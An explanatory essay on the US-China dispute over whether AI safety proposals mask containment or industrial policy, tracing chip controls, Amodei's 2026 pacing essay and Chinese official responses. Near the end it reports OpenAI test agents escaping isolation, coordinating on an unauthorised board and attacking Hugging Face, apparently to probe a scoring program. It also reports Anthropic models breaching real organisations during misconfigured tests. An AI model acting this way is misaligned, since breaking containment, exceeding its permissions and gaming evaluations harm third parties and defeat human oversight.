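# AI Safety Proposals as Containment or Industrial Policy: The Dispute Between the United States and China

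## The dispute, its terms and how motives can be tested

American and Chinese officials, companies and researchers have all proposed ways to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe, and critics have often said the real purpose of these proposals is to hold back a rival country or protect a domestic industry. An exchange in September 2026 illustrates much of the dispute. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and to crack down on smuggling. By Monday, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry had responded by criticizing "fearmongering", and President Donald Trump had called the industry's alarm "a hoax", as The Straits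 Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Neither government took up Amodei's call for a slowdown.

Trump complained that slowing down would help China, while Chinese state newspapers complained that the plan was meant to hurt it. These objections do not fit together well because they respond to different parts of the same essay. A slowdown in American laboratories would, other things equal, let Chinese ones catch up, while a chip embargo would make it harder for them to do so. Accusations about motive are easy to make in this dispute, and checking one requires first identifying which measure it is about.

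### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. The frontier moves every few months, so rule makers have to define it with numbers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants these thresholds reviewed at least once a year.

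Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models. It matters so much politically because models improve as developers train them with more of it, and because chips, unlike ideas or software, are physical objects that customs officers can stop. Export controls are rules that ban or require a licence for the sale of chips, chipmaking machines or other technology abroad. The United States uses them to keep the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, but they have gaps. NDTV pointed out that Chinese users can remotely rent the best American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia.

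The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, so that others can run it on their own machines and modify it. This makes the model cheap to use and hard for any one supplier to withdraw, but it also prevents the developer from supervising its use. The Portuguese-language report *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026) summarises a July 2026 letter in which Amodei argued that open-weight models are potentially riskier than closed ones, wherever they come from, because safeguards and monitoring are difficult to apply. He added that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models.

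Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often distill their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. It is connected to the dispute over chips because, as Amodei argued in his letter, distillation takes far less compute than training from scratch and so lets Chinese firms build better models than their chips would normally allow.

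Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes it as companies taking adequate time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more strictly as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. A company could meet Amodei's definition by following a careful procedure, whereas the AI Futures Project's requires somebody to set a capability limit and hold developers below it for a while. Amodei's plan relies on embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with lasting, employee-like access to an AI company. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

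Since September 2026, the Trump administration has called artificial intelligence in general "super intelligence," a term that elsewhere means AI far beyond human ability.

People in the dispute accuse one another of industrial policy, containment and regulatory capture. Industrial policy is state action meant to strengthen chosen domestic industries or firms. Containment is a policy of limiting a rival state's power, here by limiting its access to technology. Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, used this last phrase to criticize Amodei's plan.

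Industrial policy and containment need not involve dishonesty. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that the country must treat AI "as a strategic industry" (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Amodei wrote that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible". Both men said openly that they wanted an advantage. It is harder to prove the narrower charge of pretext, which is that somebody gave safety as the reason for a measure when the real reason was advantage.

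In international relations, securitization is the process by which someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts the claim, making possible exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). Real threats can be securitized as easily as imaginary ones, so showing that a government has securitized AI does not show that the danger is made up. In his article, Chen both securitizes AI and objects to securitization by others. He warned that countries ahead in AI may invoke national security to impose technology controls, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), and he also presented hostile uses of AI as a direct threat to China's "political security, institutional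 security and ideological security".

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind, even though both may be sincere about defence. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described something close to this, saying each country wants to make sure that the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". If Washington withholds chips because it fears Chinese military AI, Beijing has reason to build a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off, and that industry then gives Washington a new reason for fear.

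### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers in this field usually distinguish between AI safety and AI security. Safety is mostly about unintended harm, such as a model escaping its developers' control, while security is about enemies, thieves and saboteurs. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both, so a translator has to render 人工智能安全 as "AI safety", "AI security" or both. Official English texts also mix the two terms. The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* translates *anquan* as "safety" in "AI safety risks" and as "security" in "equal emphasis on development and security".

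TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, has issued rules for generative AI services that appear in English under both "safety" and "security". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the title of the 2023 draft as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) cites the 2024 rules as "Security Requirements". A reader who saw only the titles might expect two unrelated documents, one about AI escaping human control and the other about hacking.

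Neither title is wrong. Wasil and Durgin quote a clause telling providers to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, a concern familiar to safety researchers in California. They also quote a list of forbidden content that opens with incitement to subvert state power, and a rule that providers suspend users who enter "unhealthy" prompts three times in a row or five times in a day. CSET notes more than 30 risks in its introduction to the finished standard, including biased algorithms, leaked personal data, copyright breaches and answers to questions about China's political system. The standard also has a clause on the supply chain for the underlying hardware.

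Well-informed people therefore interpret the same Chinese promise in opposite ways. In December 2024, Chinese AI companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a pledge on *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw a "strong similarity" between Chinese and foreign thinking about catastrophic risk in the pledge. Alex Colville disagreed in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He found that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to official standards that list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and concluded that the pledge was probably a Party-led initiative that put political security first.

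Colville has good evidence of what the companies knew the word could include, but weaker evidence of what they meant by it in this pledge, since the TC260 rules cover self-replicating models as well as political speech. It is safer to ignore the title and look at the hazards listed under it.

Even that does not always separate safety from industrial policy. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen's remedies for AI risks include more research into computing chips and basic software. If being cut off from foreign technology counts as a danger, then a domestic chip industry is a safety measure, and an American who calls Chen's safety language a cover for industrial policy relies on a distinction Chen does not draw. Amodei blurs a similar distinction in English when he includes a lead over China among the conditions for safety.

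### Four tests for a pretext

Nobody can inspect a motive directly. But a person who wants protection from a hazard and a person who wants an advantage over a competitor would tend to write a rule differently, and to behave differently once it became inconvenient. Four questions get at the difference:

1. Does the measure's scope fit the stated hazard?
2. Does it bind the side that proposes it?
3. Does the proposer bear a cost?
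4. Is the measure traded for unrelated concessions?

A rule's scope can be too wide, covering products unrelated to the hazard, or too narrow, exempting an equally dangerous product because a friendly company makes it. Whether the scope fits depends on which hazard the proposer named, and Amodei's July letter named two. His main worry was that authoritarian governments would use AI for military dominance and repression, and his secondary worry was that anyone might misuse a powerful model for a cyber or biological attack. A chip ban aimed at China fits the first worry closely but the second only in part, since a dangerous model could come from anywhere. The test must use the hazard as the proposer first stated it, because a defender can always come up with a hazard later that fits the rule exactly.

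One test of motive is whether a measure binds its author. This is easy to apply to an inspection regime but awkward to apply to an export control, which by its nature restricts sales to somebody else. An export control can instead be checked for a matching limit at home. Amodei's September essay contains both kinds of measure. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for competitors, which binds his own company, while the chip restrictions fall on chipmakers and Chinese buyers. The test has to be applied to each measure separately, because some measures in an essay can pass while others fail.

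Sincere and insincere proposers can use identical words, so a loss that only a sincere proposer would accept helps to tell them apart. It must be a net loss, and the proposer's own account of it is not enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Sacks replied to the September essay that AI companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, in which case going slower might save money. In the September essay, Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may well be a sensible way to design a policy that companies will accept, but it makes support for coordinated pacing weaker evidence of motive than a slowdown undertaken alone.

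The question about trading matters because a lower tariff does not make a chip any safer if the chip would help an adversary build a weapon. A government that drops a safety measure in return for market access has at least shown how highly it ranked the hazard. Swapping one safety commitment for another, such as looser controls for inspections, is different because the bargain is still about the hazard. A government may also give up a measure it believes in because it is under pressure from another country. China can restrict the rare earths that American manufacturers need, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" for that reason.

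A hypothetical case illustrates the tests. Suppose a government says it fears models that could help someone make a pathogen. It requires laboratory-style testing of every model, foreign or domestic, above a set level of biological capability. Its own leading company has to delay a profitable release by four months, and the government rejects a trading partner's offer of cheap gas in return for an exemption. This measure passes the tests. Now suppose the same government cites the same pathogen but bans all foreign models, including translation software, and leaves equally capable domestic models untested. Its companies gain the customers, and the government lifts the ban the week the gas contract is signed. This measure fails all four tests and could fairly be called a pretext.

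The tests rarely give such clear results for real measures, partly because motives are mixed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a hostile reading of Amodei's essay, Karpf (2026) grants for the sake of argument that the concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sincere concern and commercial interest can coexist. The tests can show that safety considerations shaped a measure, or that they apparently did not, but they cannot measure how much of the motive was safety.

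Different parts of a government may also have different motives, so evidence about one is only weak evidence about another. Trump spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against AI, while Vice President JD Vance conceded that the technology carries risks worth considering, as reported in NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*. In China, the state-owned China Daily called the American proposals "self-serving" on 14 September. The same day, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Chinese standards body issued a framework warning of "recursive self-improvement", AI that helps to build its own successors, which was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down.

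A proposal can also fail a test for mundane reasons. Officials in a hurry may write rules too broadly, or they may leave out domestic companies because the law gives them no power over those companies. A clever proposer can also pass a test by accepting a small loss for a large gain.

The most common mistake in this dispute is to treat the benefit a proposer gets from a rule as proof of the proposer's motive. A company that sells closed models gains from rules against open-weight ones whether or not its executives ever considered that gain, and a country with the best chips gains from chip controls even if every official who wrote them was thinking about weapons. Establishing a motive takes more evidence, and the most useful evidence comes from cases where safety and advantage conflicted and the proposer had to choose between them.

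## How AI safety became a national-security question

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if people built a machine far more capable than themselves, it might pursue goals they had never intended and resist correction. He did not link this danger to any particular country. He was writing for other researchers and curious lay readers, and no government measure followed.

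Bostrom also suggested in the book that the first project to build such a machine might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world. This idea later interested defence officials. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps, two of which make nearly the same forecast. Both the "extinction doctrine" and the "dominance doctrine" expect AI to take over AI research and sharply speed up progress, but they disagree about whether people can control the result. Under the extinction doctrine they cannot, and everybody loses, while under the dominance doctrine they can, and the first country to get there may be able to disarm all the others. Someone who accepts Bostrom's forecast but has a little more confidence in engineers can therefore honestly argue for trying to win the race.

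In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought researchers and company leaders to Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles. Two of these were that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that there should be no arms race in autonomous weapons. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but they were not binding.

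### China's plan and the American commission

By the time of Asilomar, at least one senator was already describing AI as a national-security issue. In the fall of 2016, a year when the most famous AI result was a program that won at the board game Go, Ted Cruz opened a Senate hearing by warning that ceding leadership in AI to China, Russia and others could have "grave implications for national security", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

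In July 2017 China's State Council issued a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan also told Chinese officials to prepare laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing AI security, but Americans paid most attention to the 2030 target. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea of an AI race, traces American fear of losing that race to this plan. The fear was a little older, as Cruz's hearing shows, but the plan gave the people who held it a Chinese government document to cite.

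Company executives also invoked competition with China, often while seeking public money or fewer restrictions. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most things people can.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to New Yorker reporting that Transformer cites. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Transformer is also an interested party. It discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks in its story.

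Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In 2021 the commission told Congress and the president that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. It asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

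Some of the same people worked on both subjects. Transformer reports that WIRED traced the key work on the chip controls to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and then worked at Schmidt's commission. So the researchers' worry about superintelligence had reached the security agencies before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before anyone measured a dangerous capability in a language model.

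### Two letters, an order and a memorandum

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. It covers 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. The researchers used software to label what each sentence about AI described, then read selected passages themselves. After the launch, coverage rose about tenfold and journalists linked AI more closely with danger.

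In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the more than 30,000 people who eventually signed. The signatories cited disinformation, lost jobs and loss of control as reasons, and did not mention China.

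Schmidt, one of the letter's critics, told the Australian Financial Review that April that a six-month pause would simply benefit China. That worry is reasonable if only American companies pause, but the letter was addressed to all laboratories, and Schmidt assumed that Chinese ones would ignore it. No major laboratory paused, so his assumption was never tested.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did a few Chinese scientists, including Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. The signatories proposed no specific measures, which probably made the statement easier to sign.

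Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons were already common among researchers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including lessons about deterrence, non-proliferation and control of key materials. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body, is a discouraging example. One of the reviewed works concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, and Chinese critics now say something very similar about American AI proposals.

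A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six sessions on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, hearing 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted the witnesses by affiliation and looked for recurring themes in their testimony. She found that they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and that speakers dismissed alternatives to their preferred rules as anything from infeasible to "anti-American". Her study is a close reading of a small set of hearings, so it cannot show whether such language was becoming more common.

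President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the first large measure to follow from these developments. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry in emergencies, to make developers report their training plans and safety-test results to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold no publicly known model had reached. The order defined the models it covered by their possible risks to national security, and listed three: help with making biological and other weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception, which had been Bostrom's worry.

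Within days, the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. Britain announced its own on 2 November to evaluate the risks of frontier models, as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) recounts.

On 24 October 2024, Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, which Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, presented to officers and officials at the National Defense University. The memorandum made the new American AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for companies that wanted their models tested before release, and told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. It also told intelligence agencies to help protect American AI companies from foreign spies, and directed the armed forces to use more AI. The memorandum was both a safety policy and a plan to stay ahead of China, because the administration regarded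 the two as one policy.

### DeepSeek and the renamed institutes

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The same day, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best model on mathematics and coding. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

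David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said DeepSeek's R1 model showed that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO". The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, six months before R1's release, so R1 gave Sacks a better argument for the decision but cannot have been the reason for it.

R1 did lead Congress to pay more attention to Chinese models themselves. Members of both parties introduced a bill to keep foreign adversaries' AI out of federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Democrat on the House committee on China, called such systems "a direct threat to our national security", as quoted in Cheddar's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*.

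In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, treats the summit as the point where official talk moved from safety to "action". Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on national security and crime. Its press release was titled *Tackling AI Security Risks to Unleash Growth and Deliver Plan for Change*. The institute's name in Chinese would not change, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

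The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that his predecessors had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he also promised that CAISI would hold AI systems to national security standards, and he assigned it to look for security flaws and foreign influence in Chinese models.

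It is hard to say how much these name changes mattered. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) notes that each had its own cause, but finds a common shift away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects to merging the two vocabularies at all, because it can weaken the strict risk limits engineers have long applied to military systems. In Britain, at least, the name probably changed more than the work did. The institute kept testing frontier models for dangerous skills, and its tests proved important in 2026.

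American witnesses followed Chinese speeches closely. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China lacked some core AI technologies and had to "face up to the gap". Tarun Chhabra, who by then ran national security policy at Anthropic, quoted this to a Senate committee in December as evidence that the Communist Party was mobilising to catch up with the United States and pass it (Chhabra, 2025). He was another of the officials whom WIRED connected with the 2022 chip controls. At the same session Xi also spoke of unprecedented risks from AI and called for early-warning systems.

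### Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face attack

As late as March 2026, a congressional hearing on AI and security could still be entirely about China. That month, witnesses from Scale AI, Boston Dynamics and the drone industry's trade association warned a House subcommittee about Chinese AI and robots in American markets, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks From PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026). At least some of these witnesses represented firms with Chinese competitors.

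On 7 April Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at breaking into computers to release to the public. To get into a well-maintained system, an attacker has to find an unfixed flaw and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. Earlier models had become fairly good at finding flaws but rarely managed to write exploits. When Anthropic tested its models on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack.

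Those figures are Anthropic's own, and alarming results also make its product look impressive. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a separate test on a simulated corporate network, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The test shows that the capability is real, but not that the model could take over a well-guarded company, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it.

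The Trump administration had opposed restrictions on frontier laboratories since 2025, but soon after the announcement some of its members began to say that some regulation might be prudent, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. An executive order then set up voluntary government oversight of new models for 30 days before release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the sidelines of Trump's summit with Xi in May that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would work out how to keep such models away from nonstate actors.

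Bessent still saw AI as a race, and before the summit he had written that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". At a hearing in June, lawmakers of both parties similarly discussed cyber security together with keeping the lead over China, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution AI race must be America not China*. The opening statement by the chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, also moves directly from AI's effect on cyber defence to distillation by Chinese companies and the spread of Chinese models among American programmers.

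The reaction in China was similar. ChinaFile reports that Chinese officials asked for access to Mythos Preview and did not get it. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said that agents and computing power would determine who won the contest to build the next generation of "offensive and defensive systems".

Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what was supposed to be a closed environment.

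METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR judged that the main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

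The Hugging Face attack was much closer to Bostrom's worries than to Cruz's. The agents belonged to an American company and did something their makers had not intended, and China was not involved. American officials were divided in their response. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported. Later that month his government agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and in October he put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

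### What the text studies measured

Several researchers have tried to measure how people talk about AI, which is a useful check on a history based on selected quotations. The largest study of the press, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. It found 125,567 that mentioned AI and looked for phrases belonging to four narratives about it.

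| Story about AI | Uses, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 0.2% |

The Killer Robots category is the study's closest measure of safety fears, since its search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". In 2015 it was almost as common as Competition, but by 2020 it was the rarest of the four categories. Competition's share also peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan, and levelled out after an initial decline. This fits poorly with the idea that the plan set off a wave of talk about an AI race, at least in the general press. But the measure is crude. The software counted words such as "battle" or "rivalry" near a mention of AI, so an article about Google competing with Amazon could count as well as one about America competing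 with China. More than 95 percent of the articles fell into none of the four categories.

Companies' own vocabulary changed later. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracked word combinations on OpenAI's website and in its publications. Mentions of safety on the website were rare from 2016 to 2018 but rose fivefold in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI increasingly used the word alongside "risk", "committee" and "security". Governments began writing rules in the same period, so OpenAI may have been adopting its regulators' language as much as they were adopting OpenAI's.

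Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that five people testified about AI at congressional hearings in 2017 and 102 did in 2025. Industry's share of witnesses rose from 13 to 37 percent. These figures do not show whether the witnesses discussed China.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official American, European and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025 by mapping which words tend to occur within 15 words of each other. The words most strongly tied to "safety" in the American texts were "robustness" and "reliability", while the word most strongly tied to *anquan* in the Chinese texts was "stability". This suggests that Chinese officials had made AI safety a matter of state security more than American officials had. The choice of documents may exaggerate the difference, because words like "privacy", "education" and "employment" rank high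 in the American network, and the collection therefore seems heavy on consumer protection and civil rights. The study also does not track change from year to year.

None of these studies measures how officials spoke before and after Mythos Preview, so the only evidence for 2026 is the order of events.

### Rivalry or evidence

One explanation is that rivalry with China turned AI safety into a security issue before there was much evidence of danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who goes further and says that "US-associated actors" constructed almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. The other explanation is that AI became a security issue because it became dangerous, and that tests and incidents eventually made this hard to deny.

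The order of events up to 2022 favours rivalry with China as the explanation. Cruz's speech, the commission's report and the first chip controls all came before ChatGPT, and long before any model could do what Mythos Preview did. A defender of those officials could fairly answer that they had seen GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and sensibly predicted where the technology was heading. Their forecast has held up well, but it was still a forecast, and the commission said Americans should be concerned about China's "plans, resources and progress".

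Researchers' arguments and public alarm about ChatGPT explain Biden's 2023 executive order better than either rivalry with China or evidence of danger. The order placed its reporting duties on developers in the United States, which would be odd if the only aim were to beat China. Biden's officials also could not point to a model that had crossed their threshold or helped anyone build a weapon. Rivalry does explain why nobody paused AI development.

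The 2024 election explains much of what happened in Washington in 2025, including the repeal of the 2023 order. DeepSeek's R1 model was real evidence of capability, but officials used it to judge who was catching up rather than what the model could help someone do. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that since 2022 companies and governments have used the arms race mainly as a reason to remove safety rules. That argument fits Sacks's comment on R1 well but fits the 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum poorly, because Biden's officials also worried about China and added rules.

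The spring of 2026 is the best evidence for the other side, because little else had changed. The president, the rival and the lobbyists were the same in May as in March, yet an administration that had spent a year opposing restrictions asked American companies to let the government see their models before release and began talking to Beijing. If rivalry alone explained its policy, we would expect Washington to have simply enjoyed the lead. Amodei gives the same account in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He says he had asked mainly for transparency rules while the risks were unclear, and that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are of strategic consequence. Although he has an interest in saying so, the British test supports him on the capability, if not on every conclusion he draws from it.

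That test also makes it harder to choose between the two explanations. The British government set up its institute in 2023, when the dangers were still mostly hypothetical. Without the institute, the only figures on Mythos Preview's attack skills might have been Anthropic's, so the officials who set it up before they had that evidence helped make independent evidence available later.

Officials responded more strongly to evidence of some hazards than of others. Mythos Preview raised the prospect of criminals or foreign agents getting a powerful new weapon, a kind of threat that security agencies have always dealt with. An executive order followed within about two months. The Hugging Face attack was better evidence of AI acting outside its makers' control. By early October it had led to investigations, a channel for reporting incidents and a new job for the director of national intelligence,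 but no binding federal rule on how American companies contain their own AI agents.

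## The Chinese case that American safety proposals are containment

Chinese critics made a version of this argument before Amodei's September essay. On 14 May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper describing two possible futures for 2028. In one, the United States leads China in AI by 12 to 24 months, and in the other the two countries are roughly level. Anthropic preferred the first, and recommended tighter chip controls, penalties for distillation and a bigger push to sell American AI abroad. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, replied that an AI company had no business telling Washington how to contain China, and that Anthropic was doing so to protect its sales.

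In September Amodei made similar requests alongside his call for a slowdown, and many more people in China responded. Foreign reports often attributed all the responses to "Beijing", but the people responding had different objections and different levels of authority.

### Who said what

The Foreign Ministry said the least. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun was answering a question at a regular press conference on 14 September. Besides the line about fearmongering, he said AI matters to the wellbeing of all humanity and that all parties should promote its "open and inclusive development" (Chen Qingrui, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). His quoted remarks do not mention chips or Anthropic's motives.

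The Commerce Ministry was blunter, but it may have been responding to American accusations about distillation rather than to the essay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". ABC News reports a similar remark, that the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", as part of the ministry's answer to the distillation accusations, which the FBI and two other agencies had made a few days before the essay appeared. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) also connects the monopoly charge with distillation, and adds that Beijing accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry may have made both remarks, but its words are weak evidence of an official Chinese view of the slowdown.

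Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks from AI in an article published on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by China's internet regulator. The fourth is the most detailed official statement of the containment charge. Chen wrote that certain countries have built up advantages in AI theory, model design and computing power. He accused them of using blacklists of foreign companies, technology controls, monopolies over industry standards and closed-source ecosystems, in the name of "safeguarding national security", to keep other countries from advanced equipment (JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reprints the passage in Chinese). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* says Chen was criticizing the United States without naming it.

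Reports disagree about whether Chen was also answering Amodei. The Insider, a Russian-language outlet relaying The Washington Post, says he directly linked the slowdown initiative to American chip controls. But the quotation it gives as proof joins a sentence from the fourth risk to one that Cowhig's translation places in the introduction, and neither mentions a slowdown. Business Standard found no reference to the slowdown calls in Chen's article. Chen published within about a day of Amodei, so he had probably written most of the article before Amodei published. It shows what a senior security official thought of American technology controls in general.

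Two state newspapers alleged that the slowdown plan was itself a containment plan. Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily, published an editorial on 13 September calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily followed with its own editorial a day later. Such editorials usually stay close to the official line, but they do not commit the government to anything.

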